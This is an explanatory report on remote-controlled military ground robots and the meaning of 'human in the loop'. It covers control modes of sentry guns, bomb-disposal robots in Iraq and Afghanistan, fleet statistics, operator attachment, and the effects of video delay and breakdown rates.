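# Remote-controlled ground robots in Iraq, Afghanistan and Gaza, and the human in the loop

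## What remote control means and where the human stands in the loop

A tele-operated ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle that a person drives and works from a distance, seeing through its cameras. As early as 1904, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo tested a radio control system on a three-wheeled vehicle. Armies began to use such machines in large numbers after 2001, when American and allied troops in Afghanistan and Iraq wanted to examine home-made bombs without walking up to them. Ground robots have since guarded positions, demolished buildings and carried supplies, and some have carried guns.

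When people worry about armed robots, officials and manufacturers usually reply that there is "a human in the loop". Roughly, this means that a person takes part in the decision to use force. The phrase doesn't specify what part the person plays, what information they have, or whose orders they follow. Answering those questions requires knowing how the robots work.

### The machine and its control cycle

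The vehicle can be almost any size. The XM1216, a US Army version of the PackBot robot, weighs 13 kilograms and carries less than 3. The Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle, weighs 1.4 tonnes and can reach 80 kilometres an hour. Depending on its job, a robot may have a jointed arm, a plough blade or a remote weapon station, which is a gun on a powered mount that an operator elsewhere aims and fires using a screen.

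The operator sees through the robot's cameras, which often include a thermal camera for the dark. The control link is the radio, cable or network that carries commands to the robot and video back to the operator's console. The console can be as simple as a screen and a video-game controller, but robot arms need more elaborate controls. The operator may set the speed of each joint with switches or a joystick, or may move a small copy of the arm, which the real one follows. Motors in the copy can push back, so that the operator feels it when a bolt sticks.

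Suppose the operator wants to steer the robot around a parked car in an alley. The robot's camera takes an image, and its electronics compress the image and send it over the link to the console, which displays it. The operator sees the car, judges the gap and pushes the joystick to the left. The console transmits the push as a command, the robot's computer converts the command into speeds for the left and right tracks, and the robot turns. The camera sends back the new view, and the operator adjusts the steering again. This cycle runs continuously while the robot is moving, always with some latency, which is the delay between an event at one end and its effect at the other.

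The operator knows only what the sensors pick up and the communications link delivers, and the robot responds only to commands that reach it. Designers also have to decide in advance whether the robot will stop, drive back, or carry on when no commands arrive.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to most uses of "human in the loop" but accepts that robotic control involves a real loop, because information comes in from the sensors and instructions go back to the motors. It contrasts this with the everyday sense, in which a colleague who keeps you in the loop only keeps you informed. An officer who watches the robot's video on a second screen, with no control and no way to reach the operator, is in the loop only in the everyday sense.

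### Eight functions in the use of force

Human control is easier to identify in driving than in firing. Deccan Herald described a demonstration at an army training school in which three technicians ran three robots with wireless controllers. One technician swivelled the camera on an armed robot until a sniper on a rooftop came into view, and then "the machine gun points and fires in two rapid bursts". That sentence does not show whether the technician or software aimed the gun, or who pulled the trigger.

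It helps to break the use of force into eight functions:

- **Move:** bring the machine to where it can see or shoot.
- **Search:** look over the area.
- **Detect:** notice that something is there.
- **Identify:** work out what it is, for instance a fighter, a farmer or a stray dog.
- **Decide:** settle whether to use force against it.
- **Aim:** point the weapon.
- **Fire:** release the shot.
- **Abort:** call the attack off while that is still possible.

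A person can perform all eight, as with a purely tele-operated robot, or only one or two. Writers on autonomous weapons often use coarser divisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), for example, treats autonomy as a spectrum across movement, sensing, identifying and engaging. "Engaging" is too broad for this report because it covers deciding, aiming, firing and aborting, and a soldier may control one of these and not the others. For each machine discussed below, the question is who performs each of the eight.

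### In, on and out of the loop

The three loop terms concern the last part of that list. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot use force until a person approves or triggers it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets, and nobody can approve or stop the attack in time. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, uses much the same three categories. Governments have their own definitions.

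A gun with a human in the loop doesn't fire if the person does nothing, but one with a human on the loop does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) formally defines a human as on the loop when the process reaches a decision by default and the human can only prevent, change or override it. By this definition, even a supervisor who watches closely, agrees with the machine and lets it proceed has contributed nothing causally to the shot. The paper leaves the moral weight of that watchfulness as a separate question.

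The same hardware can work in all three ways. The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret, made by the company DODAAM, that finds people with ordinary and infrared cameras and can reportedly lock on to a human-sized target at 3 kilometres in daylight. Its history is in SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. DODAAM first designed the turret to carry out every step alone, including a spoken warning to whomever it had detected. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, and the company then built in three modes. The turret stands still, so "move" drops out, and the other functions divide roughly like this:

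| Function | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Operator, through the cameras | Machine, with an operator watching | Machine |
| Decide | Operator | Machine, unless the operator overrides | Machine |
| Aim | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Operator, after a password unlocks the gun | Machine | Machine |
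| Abort | Operator | Operator | Nobody in real time |

According to DODAAM, all its customers at the time had chosen the first column. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the manufacturer's own statement, and the setting can change without altering how the gun looks. DODAAM also sells a version mounted on an unmanned ground vehicle.

Published accounts disagree about which modes another South Korean sentry gun, Samsung's SGR-A1, has. SIPRI says it can only alert an operator, who then takes over. Human Rights Watch also reported that it could not fire without a human command, but added that the journal of an engineers' institute had said it had an automatic mode.

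The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is less clear than the one between "in" and "on". *Warfare* (2026) calls it a difference of degree rather than kind, because many weapons allow oversight in principle but act too fast for it to be practical. One example is the C-RAM, a gun system that the United States deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator is formally on the loop but has only half a second to override it, according to the robotics writer Peter W. Singer, cited by Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch classes the C-RAM and similar defences as automatic, a step short of fully autonomous, because they carry out a programmed response to incoming munitions. However, its general definition of a fully autonomous weapon includes those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop.

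### The operator and the commander

"The human" in these phrases is often more than one person. The operator works the controls, and the commander has the authority to order or permit force. In a small team one soldier may do both, but the SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least two people for each gun, an operator and a commander.

The operator may search, identify, aim and fire while a commander decides whether to shoot. The commander may be watching the same video or may have only the operator's spoken description of it. The commander may permit a single shot or give a standing order that covers anyone who enters a certain area. A human is in the loop in each of these cases, but the commander may have seen very little before deciding, and may have left the operator little to decide.

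A commander's order does not by itself put a human in the loop either. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, discusses a pilot who gives instructions to unmanned aircraft flying alongside, much as a coach calls plays. He finds no agreement on whether that pilot is in the loop of an attack that follows. He notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would class a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. Under the definitions above, Rasmussen is right as long as nobody can step in afterwards.

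### Machines that drive themselves

Remote control depends on who directs the robot's movements. A robot is under direct remote control if an operator steers every metre. It has task-level autonomy if the operator marks a point on a map and the machine works out how to get there. Between these, robotics courses such as Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, distinguish shared control, where person and computer work on the same task at once, from traded control, where one hands the task to the other and may take it back.

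Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, an early computer-controlled laboratory arm. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and the machine handled the well-defined ones. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator put the gripper on the nut once and stored a routine in which the arm grasped the nut, turned it 180 degrees and pulled. If the arm met resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the gripper let go, turned back and began again. The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

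Engineers call this supervisory control, and much of the loop vocabulary developed around it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms at different degrees of automation. It is usually cited as the source of levels of automation, a ten-step scale from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. The phrase "human in the loop" is older. DiNapoli found it in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA.

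A robot can drive itself while a person makes every decision to fire. The manufacturer of the Guardium, which could carry weapons, advertised programmed patrols along a border route, but this does not show that the vehicle could fire on its own.

Conversely, a vehicle can have a human driver, aboard or at a console, and a weapon that fires on its own. Active protection systems, which are small launchers on armoured vehicles that shoot down incoming rockets, leave no time for human approval. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. Published details of one such system, the Israeli Trophy, suggest that on an unmanned vehicle it shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails.

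Much of the confusion about where the human stands comes from treating these functions as one. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop for driving the car as a whole, but on the loop for managing speed and distance. He concludes that the military should stop using the loop as a standard and ask for meaningful human control instead, a proposal discussed later. A more modest remedy is to name the function each time, as in "a human in the loop for firing", so that someone can check the claim.

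### Three legal principles

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to an attack by robot as to any other. Three of its principles come up repeatedly:

- **Distinction:** those who fight must distinguish between civilians and combatants, and may direct attacks only at military targets.
- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
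- **Precaution:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

The rule of distinction applies mainly to identifying a target, proportionality to deciding whether to attack, and precaution to every step from the first search to the abort. The sentry guns that SIPRI examined recognise people chiefly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. With a human in the loop, a person looking at a screen must make that judgement, and can fulfil the duty to call off an attack only if a stop command reaches the gun.

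## 2001–2011: bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan and Iraq

American forces used two small tracked robots, PackBot and TALON, for much of their bomb-disposal work in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers drove both by remote control, although the research programme behind them had aimed to build robots that needed much less driving.

### From the laboratory to the caves

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Tactical Mobile Robotics programme in 1997. The agency wanted robots that would fit in a rucksack, work in teams and find their own way once an operator had set them a task. *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group* (Everett, 2016), about a US Navy robotics laboratory, describes a test of one such robot in an abandoned hospital in Texas. The robot had to find a room that might contain a biological hazard.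 It succeeded in five of eight trials when the researchers gave it the room's approximate position, and in five of twelve when it had to find the room by a warning sign on the wall.

The company later called iRobot built the programme's Urbie robot, which became the prototype for PackBot. According to NASA, whose Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on Urbie, the robot could climb several flights of stairs without the operator steering it. TALON's origins are less clear. Wells and Deguire (2005), in *TALON*, write that the engineering firm Foster-Miller first developed it under the same DARPA programme. Everett lists Foster-Miller among the programme's early contractors, but for "mission packages", the equipment a robot carries.

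According to Everett, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cut short DARPA's plan to give PackBot intelligent behaviours, and the programme's manager took several remote-controlled robots into the field instead. Troops got machines that a person had to steer, presumably because those were the ones that were ready.

It is hard to establish which robots went where in the first months. QinetiQ North America, Foster-Miller's parent company, said in a press release, *2,000th TALON Military Robot Deployed* (2008), that TALONs had searched the rubble of the World Trade Center for 45 days and nights. Everett worked at the site for about a week with three URBOTs, his laboratory's tracked robots. He recalls that the teams from Foster-Miller, iRobot and the University of South Florida mainly used smaller machines, and he mentions neither TALON nor PackBot at the site. TALONs may have arrived after he left,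 but the claim needs better support than a company press release.

In April 2002, Everett's laboratory sent two URBOTs and two small vehicles made by Inuktun to Afghanistan, rather than PackBots or TALONs. A Navy bomb-disposal unit took them to inspect mines and booby traps and to help clear buildings and caves.

PackBot followed that summer. According to NASA, General Jack Keane, the Army's second-highest officer, saw pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and wondered why they weren't using the robots the military had paid for. Colonel Bruce Jette then led a 90-day trial in Afghanistan, with iRobot staff on his team. The simplest PackBot weighed about 18 kilograms and had cameras but no arm. Soldiers carried it up mountainsides and sent it into caves and bunkers ahead of them.

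In Iraq the robots' main job was dealing with improvised explosive devices (IEDs), the home-made bombs that insurgents buried beside roads or hid in cars and houses. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter 2013), a dissertation on bomb technicians and their robots, cites an estimate that these bombs caused over 70 per cent of American combat casualties, dead and wounded, in Iraq in 2007. The military calls finding such devices and making them safe explosive ordnance disposal (EOD). iRobot produced an EOD version of PackBot with a jointed arm, and Foster-Miller supplied the larger TALON, which soldiers had already used to remove live grenades in Bosnia in 2000. The Army also bought the smaller Dragon Runner from QinetiQ. *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward 2018), an article in an Army magazine, describes TALONs and Dragon Runners rolling ahead of EOD soldiers on road-clearing missions and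 stationed at checkpoints.

### A bomb call, step by step

Ordinary troops usually found or heard about a suspected bomb and reported it to an EOD team. The team came out, stopped beyond the reach of the blast and sent a robot forward. Joseph Dyer, a retired admiral and iRobot executive, described this routine in a 2010 Scientific American interview, *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* According to Carpenter, a team had three to eight people, depending on the service and the mission. The team leader made the decisions but encouraged the others to give their opinions during the job, and not everyone on the team drove the robot.

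The operator steered the robot towards the object by watching its video. According to StrategyPage's *Iraq Adds To Its Robot Army* (2013), which cites no sources for its figures, the operator of a TALON stood 50 metres or more from a large bomb, a distance the robot covered in about half a minute. The control link had a range of up to a kilometre.

The operator then inspected the object using PackBot's arm, which could reach about 2 metres in any direction. A zoom camera at the end of the arm let the operator look from some way off before moving the robot closer. The team had to work out what would set the bomb off. Carpenter lists pressure-sensitive bars, trip wires, infrared and magnetic triggers, and remote control, and notes that insurgents sometimes wired several bombs together. Some PackBots also carried Fido, a sensor that detects traces of explosive in the air. The operator could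 raise it to the cab of a truck or push it under a car, and an indicator on the display showed whether explosive was present.

The team could then use the arm to work on the bomb with a tool or to collect parts of it as evidence. The arm could also lay a counter-charge, an explosive meant to destroy or disable the bomb. The operator then drove the robot back, and somebody set off the charge from a distance. If the bomb exploded early, the team might lose the robot.

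When a robot could not handle a bomb, according to Carpenter, the team leader put on a padded bomb suit and worked on the device by hand while staying in contact with the rest of the team. A technician might also have to go forward because the robot had failed. Dyer said that having to retrieve a robot that had lost its control link was "not a popular thing". Remote control delayed the need to approach a bomb, and often removed it, but the team still needed someone trained and willing to do so.

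People performed nearly all of the eight functions in the use of force. The operator moved the robot, searched with its cameras and positioned the arm or the charge, the nearest equivalent of aiming. The team identified the object, and its leader decided what to do about it. A person fired the charge, and until then the team could call the job off. The clearest exception was detection with the Fido sensor, which could detect what no human could see on the screen. Even then, a person had to steer the sensor to the right place and interpret its reading. Dyer said each robot had one operator, and that the ability to hold a heading or drive back to the last point with a signal was still to come.

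Bomb-disposal teams had about as much control over their robots as people can have. Their decisions were also easier than those facing operators of armed robots, because the target was an object. A team that mistook rubbish for a bomb wasted a charge and some time. Teams still had to keep bystanders away from the explosion, but they did not have to judge from video whether a person was a fighter.

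An explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) team had much more control over its robot than over the bomb, which insurgents could detonate even if the operator did everything correctly. Carpenter describes insurgents who watched EOD teams at work and set off the device when it would do the most harm, or who used it as bait to bring the team within range of a sniper.

### Robots bought, delivered and in use

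Published figures for the size of the fleet vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Official figures come largely from two Department of Defense planning documents, the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* and the later *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*. Bearden's wartime television report, *Military Expanding Role of Robots on the Battlefield*, gives a number for purchases, and the manufacturers published their own figures.

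| Date of figure | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,000 | TALONs delivered to the US military since 2001 | QinetiQ North America, the maker |
| May 2008 | 2,000 | TALONs delivered in total | QinetiQ North America, the maker |
| Undated | More than 6,000 | Ground robots bought by the US military since 2003 | Bearden |
| Autumn 2010 | More than 3,500 | iRobot machines with the US military and the forces of 20 allied countries | iRobot's Dyer, in Scientific American |
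| 2011 | About 8,000 | Ground robots used in the two wars up to then | Department of Defense |
| October 2013 | About 5,000 | Small robots owned by the Department of Defense | StrategyPage |
| October 2017 | More than 7,000 | Robots bought by the Army over more than a decade | An Army project manager, in Aylward |

The largest of these numbers, 8,000, is a running total and does not show how many robots were working on a given day. It presumably includes many that bombs had already destroyed. There is little evidence of how many robots were in combat zones at any one time. StrategyPage wrote in 2013 that about a third of the 5,000 were in a combat zone, or about 1,700, but the same article said there were more than 2,000 ground robots in Afghanistan alone.

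Repairs also affected how many robots were usable. QinetiQ said a TALON could return to service more than ten times, on average, after blast damage. Everett's laboratory sent reservists to Iraq on six-month rotations from 2004 to 2007 to staff a robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad.

A bomb-disposal mission does not always involve a bomb, since a robot can be sent to a suspicious object that turns out to be harmless. In May 2005 Wells and Deguire wrote that TALONs had been on over ten thousand bomb-disposal missions in Iraq alone. According to the Department of Defense's 2007 roadmap, ground robots of all kinds had "responded to" over 11,000 IED situations in both wars by October 2006. False alarms may explain why the second figure is only slightly higher, although it covers all models, both wars and almost a year and a half more.

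The 2011 roadmap reports over 125,000 robot missions by September 2010, including route clearance and the identification of suspected objects. It says that during the missions against IEDs, the teams "detected and defeated over 11,000 IEDs" with robots. Four years earlier, the same figure had been given for IED situations to which robots had only responded. The number of defeated bombs may have happened to reach the old figure, or someone may have copied the figure and described it in stronger terms. Unless the underlying records show otherwise, 11,000 is better read as a rough indication of how often robots dealt with suspected bombs than as a count of bombs they made safe.

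### Did the robots save lives?

Almost everyone involved believed that the robots saved lives. QinetiQ claimed in 2008 that TALON had helped save "thousands" of bomb technicians and combat engineers from injury or death, but gave no calculation. John Parmentola, who led the Army's Fido project, told Aylward that he keeps a plaque at home with a piece of a robot destroyed by a bomb, "saving a Soldier's life".

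Steve Roberson, a former Marine, lost five TALONs during a seven-month tour in western Iraq and later worked for their maker. When Bearden asked whether he would have lost five soldiers without the robots, Roberson said only that it was a possibility. He was right to be cautious, because a wrecked robot does not prove that a person would otherwise have been standing next to the explosion.

A story in the 2011 roadmap shows why damage to robots is hard to equate with lives saved. In the summer of 2007 an EOD operator in Iraq wrote about a TALON robot he called Gordon. It was searching a crossroads for a buried bomb when one exploded about 3 metres away. It kept searching until a second bomb turned it upside down, and was then hit by seven bullets in a firefight. After three days in the repair shop it went back to work, and a booby trap at the gate of a house destroyed it. Counting each explosion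 as a life saved would credit Gordon with three, which is probably too many, because a technician on foot would hardly have carried on after the first blast, and his team might never have let him walk into that crossroads. Soldiers could take more risks with a robot, so the damage it suffered overstates the harm that people would have suffered in its place.

Estimating how many lives the robots saved requires knowing what the teams would have done without them. They might have sent someone in a bomb suit, blown up the object from a distance or closed the road. An ideal study would compare deaths and injuries per call between teams that faced similar bombs with and without robots. Commanders had little reason to run such an experiment during a war, since it would have meant withholding robots from some of their own technicians.

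Comparing casualties before and after the robots arrived would not isolate the robots' effect, because the threat and the other defences were changing too. Scientific American cites a US general's count of 2,677 roadside-bomb incidents in Afghanistan in 2007 and 8,994 in 2009. Defense Media Network, quoting a Marine engineer officer, describes the Marines' later road-clearing programme as a mix of robots, mine-resistant vehicles and vehicle-mounted detectors. A fall in deaths could be due to any of the three.

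A bomb-disposal robot can only help with a bomb that somebody has found or suspects, so it cannot protect a patrol that drives over one without warning. Leaked data from 2010 indicated that IEDs still accounted for more than half of British and American deaths in Afghanistan, but these deaths do not show that the robots failed.

The robots very likely saved some lives. Technicians used them thousands of times to approach objects that could kill, and some of those objects exploded. The robots probably also helped protect other people, since a team that can inspect more objects at less risk can clear more roads. But there is no sound basis for putting a number on the lives saved, whether "thousands" or one soldier for each wrecked robot.

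### How operators regarded their robots

Giving a robot a name, like Gordon, was not unusual. iRobot kept a PackBot called Scooby Doo after it had done 17 bomb missions in Iraq, and a US Army recruitment video from 2010 introduced a TALON as the fourth member of a three-man team. Such stories led Julie Carpenter to ask whether operators became attached to their robots, and whether this might affect how they used them. An operator who hesitated to risk the robot could delay a job or put a person in danger instead.

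Carpenter interviewed 23 current and former members of the US military in 2011, nine in person and fourteen over Skype. All had training and field experience with robots. She had advertised for military robot users in general, but because she found most participants through earlier ones, all 23 were EOD personnel. Each session lasted about an hour and included a short questionnaire and a loosely structured interview of around 40 minutes. She then labelled passages in the transcripts by subject and grouped the labels into themes.

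Carpenter identified two themes. The first, which she calls the Human-Human Interaction Model, covers what EOD personnel expect of one another in performance, beliefs and conduct. They rarely described their work with robots in these terms. The second, the Robot Accommodation Dilemma, is that operators understood the robot was a tool, yet often gave it human or animal traits. According to PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, these included names and genders, and some operators showed a kind of empathy. In a later book, Carpenter reports that participants attributed the habit to factors such as team dynamics, loneliness, boredom, humour and how long an operator had worked with one robot.

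*Study Investigates Whether Soldiers' Attachment to Robots Affects Mission Outcomes* (2013), Nature World News' summary of the research, reports that operators admitted feeling anger and sadness when a robot was destroyed but denied that emotion ever affected their performance. Carpenter was less sure, telling University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* that emotional attachment to something will affect a person's decisions.

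Carpenter's interviews cannot settle this disagreement. People are bad at recognizing their own biases, and bomb technicians have professional reasons to say they stay calm. But Carpenter did not observe anyone deciding whether to send a robot forward, so she has no case in which attachment changed the decision. Her small sample of volunteers also cannot show how common the feelings were among EOD personnel. Her dissertation cites Kolb's online survey of 746 soldiers, which found no proof of emotional attachment to robots, though Kolb thought the stress of combat might help such bonds form.

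Anger at losing a robot is also easy to explain without attachment. Bearden put the average price at $100,000 to $200,000, and a team without a working robot was more likely to have to send someone in a bomb suit. An operator can name a robot, be upset at losing it, and still send the next one down the same road; Gordon's operator had a replacement called Flash.

### From a "petting zoo" to three models

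The Army had bought its robots in a hurry. The Marine officer in Defense Media Network says all the robots the Marines had been using were supplied to meet urgent requests from the field, with whatever technology already existed. Parmentola's Fido project was an extreme case. He wrote the selection criteria on a single sheet of paper, gave three companies half an hour each to present their robots, and chose PackBot within two hours. A tested prototype with training manuals was ready 90 days after the money arrived. The Army shipped four to Iraq for soldiers to try, and the military eventually bought more than 200.

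This speed produced a fleet of thousands of robots with different controls and expensive proprietary software, many of them able to do only one job. Aylward borrows a reporter's phrase and calls it a "petting zoo". A soldier who had learned to drive a Dragon Runner and then moved to a unit with TALONs had to learn new controls. Nearly every function depended on the operator, so such moves wasted skill as well as money.

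By January 2018 the Army had plans to replace much of this collection with three standard types. The lightest would weigh at most 11 kilograms, so that a soldier could carry it in a pack. The medium one, at 74 kilograms, would replace TALON, and the Army had already awarded Endeavor Robotics a $100 million contract to build it. The heaviest might weigh as much as 450 kilograms, enough to deal with a car bomb. All three were to follow one government-owned standard for how a robot's parts communicate with one another and with its controls. The Army could then add a new tool or better image-processing software without buying a new robot, and soldiers who changed units would not have to relearn the basics.

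## 2002–2011: what field use showed about cameras, delay and radio links

Common controls would spare soldiers some relearning but would not change the video they saw. Operators in Iraq and Afghanistan relied on video with a narrow field of view, no depth and a slight delay, sent over a radio link that could fail. Researchers had studied these problems since the 1960s, first in laboratories and later with rescue robots, so much of the best evidence comes from outside the two wars.

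### Seeing through the robot's cameras

A robot's camera usually takes in a much narrower view than a person's eyes, so the operator can miss somebody standing just outside the picture. A person walking down an alley can glance sideways in a fraction of a second, but the operator has to turn the camera or the whole robot, and meanwhile loses sight of what is in front.

A single camera also doesn't provide the depth perception that people get from two eyes. The operator has to judge distance from shadows, the apparent size of familiar objects and how the picture changes as the robot moves. On a small robot, the camera may sit so low that a kerb hides the road beyond it.

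Operators also lacked much of what a driver normally hears and feels. Some robots transmitted sound. Army Technology, a trade website, lists two-way audio for PackBot and a microphone for the Andros, a larger bomb-disposal robot made by Remotec. But the operator could not feel the tracks slip or the body begin to lean. A camera fixed to the robot leans with it, so a dangerous slope can look level on the screen. PackBot had an inclinometer to measure tilt and a compass to measure heading, which helped, but the operator had to read them from a display.

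*Situation awareness* is knowing what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, a research review for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) warned that distance from the scene can weaken an operator's situation awareness and make the mission less effective. The causes they list include delay, flat images, low frame rates and low bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry each second). Low bandwidth forces a choice between a blurred picture and a jerky one, and either makes it hard to tell a rifle from a shovel.

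In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) followed five operators of tele-operated search robots through a realistic 16-hour disaster drill and analysed what they and their teammates said to one another. The operators struggled to build a picture of the site and asked their teammates for help. Much of the talk was about matching the robot's view to what the team already knew, and about where to search next. The later journal article by Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) reports that the operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than driving it.

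Burke's conclusion that searching with a robot is a job for a team is based on only five people in a rescue drill, without enemy fire. Still, it fits what bomb-disposal teams did in Iraq, where colleagues discussed the object on the screen. It also complicates the idea of a single human in the loop. If the operator needs a teammate's knowledge to make sense of the video, then identifying a target depends on that knowledge too, and a wrong briefing could lead a careful operator to misread a clear picture.

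Operators can pay more attention to the scene if the robot does some of the driving. *I call shotgun!*, a study of a search robot with more than 100 novice users, compared having the person drive with the robot's help to having the robot drive itself while the person stepped in. The teams performed better when the robot drove, and best when the person concentrated on the search and gave only occasional directions.

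Trained soldiers might gain less than novices did, and a robot that finds its way around a test site may get stuck in a ruined street. But the result suggests that more manual control doesn't always improve human judgement. An operator who doesn't have to steer around rubble has more time to work out who is standing in a doorway. Automating the *move* function could therefore improve human control over *identify* and *decide*.

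### Delay and the move-and-wait strategy

Engineers first studied latency with space exploration in mind. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, puts the round trip for a signal between Earth and the Moon, via a relay satellite, at five to six seconds. An operator on Earth moving a robot arm on the Moon would wait that long to see it move.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell tested how such a delay affects a person at the controls. In one experiment, people used a remote arm to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. The arm could move in two directions and close its grip.

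Operators who steer continuously under these conditions tend to overshoot. An operator pushes the arm to the left, sees no movement and pushes further, and by the time the picture updates, the arm has gone too far. The correction then arrives late as well. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators, without being told to, adopted what he called a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a short movement, stopped until the screen showed its result, and then made the next one. Engineers call each short movement *open-loop* because the operator gets no feedback while making it.

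People did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with delay from measurements made without it. In simplified form, the relation is

T ≈ T₀ + N × d

where T₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N is the number of times the operator has to stop and wait, and d is the delay. A job that takes 10 seconds and needs five waits would take about 20 seconds with a delay of 2 seconds. Fiddly jobs suffer most, because they need more separate movements and so more waits.

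Ferrell's arm was very basic, so Black repeated the test with one that could move and turn in all directions like a human arm. He produced the delay by running a video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the camera's picture, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape. The tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, so the picture was 3.5 seconds late. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. For example, the hole for the half-inch peg was an inch wide in the easier version and five-eighths of an inch wide in the harder one.

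Black made his subjects rely on the screen alone. Black drapes hid the arm from view, and noise in the subjects' headphones covered the sound of its motors and of falling objects. He also switched off the mechanism that would have let them feel resistance. But he painted the objects in contrasting black and white to make up for the poor depth and resolution of the video, which is help that operators would not have with a planted bomb.

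The subjects could do all the tasks by moving and waiting, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the parts of a task that needed the most precision. Putting the object in its final position took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay. For a bomb-disposal operator, this means that a late picture is a much bigger problem when the gripper is a few centimetres from a wire than on the drive down the road.

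Later experiments differ on how long a delay has to be before people change their behaviour. In one simulation of a space task, subjects gave up continuous control when the delay reached a quarter of a second. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, put the threshold between 1.5 and 2 seconds. There is probably no single threshold, since the tasks and controls differed.

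In early trials of the surgical study, subjects slowed down to stay accurate, so the researchers imposed a time limit and a set pace. With delays above 1.5 seconds, accuracy then fell substantially, and some subjects could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. Driving also imposes a pace. When people steered a robot vehicle along a course at up to 0.8 metres per second, with delays of up to 3 seconds, the share of time they stayed on target dropped quickly as the delay grew.

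Move-and-wait therefore works well only if the scene stays the same while the operator pauses. This is usually true of a bomb under a pile of rubbish, unless somebody is waiting to set it off, but not of a person in an alley, who will move.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any particular robot. A man is crossing an alley at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace. The video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator's screen, and a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot and take effect. The total delay is half a second, during which the man walks

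1.4 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.7 m.

The operator also needs time to notice something and press a button. If that takes 0.7 seconds, the distance becomes

1.4 m/s × (0.5 s + 0.7 s) ≈ 1.7 m.

By the time the robot responds, the man is about 1.7 metres from where he was in the image the operator acted on. He could have gone through a doorway, or someone else could have come out.

A soldier in the alley would also take time to react, and the man would walk about a metre in that time. Remote control adds only the other 0.7 metres. An operator or aiming software can allow for the delay by aiming ahead of someone who walks at a steady pace, but this doesn't work when the person does something new. If the man drops his rifle and raises his hands, the screen shows him armed for another 0.3 seconds. If the operator then sees the surrender and tries to stop the attack, the stop command is also delayed, and it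 cannot stop a bullet already fired.

The same calculation applies to the robot's own movement. Army Technology gives TALON a top speed of 8.37 kilometres an hour, or about 2.3 metres per second. If a child stepped in front of a TALON at full speed, the robot would travel 2.8 metres before it began to brake, using the invented delay and reaction time above. Driving slowly would shorten that distance, which is acceptable on a bomb call but less so under fire.

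### How often the robots broke down

*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) collected 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots in urban combat and search and rescue. On average the robots ran for 6 to 20 hours before something failed, depending on what counted as a failure. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) found the same range using 10 studies and 15 models of robot. Its sources included the rescue work at the World Trade Center, a two-year record of 13 robots in regular use, and a series of field tests, one of which produced 35 failures in 32 days.

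At these averages, a robot reliable enough to look under a car may not be reliable enough to replace a sentry, because the chance of failure rises with the length of the job. If failures are equally likely at any moment, which is a simplification, a robot that averages 6 hours between failures has about a 15 per cent chance of failing during a one-hour bomb call, and one that averages 20 hours has about a 5 per cent chance. Over a 12-hour guard shift, the chances rise to about 86 and 45 per cent.

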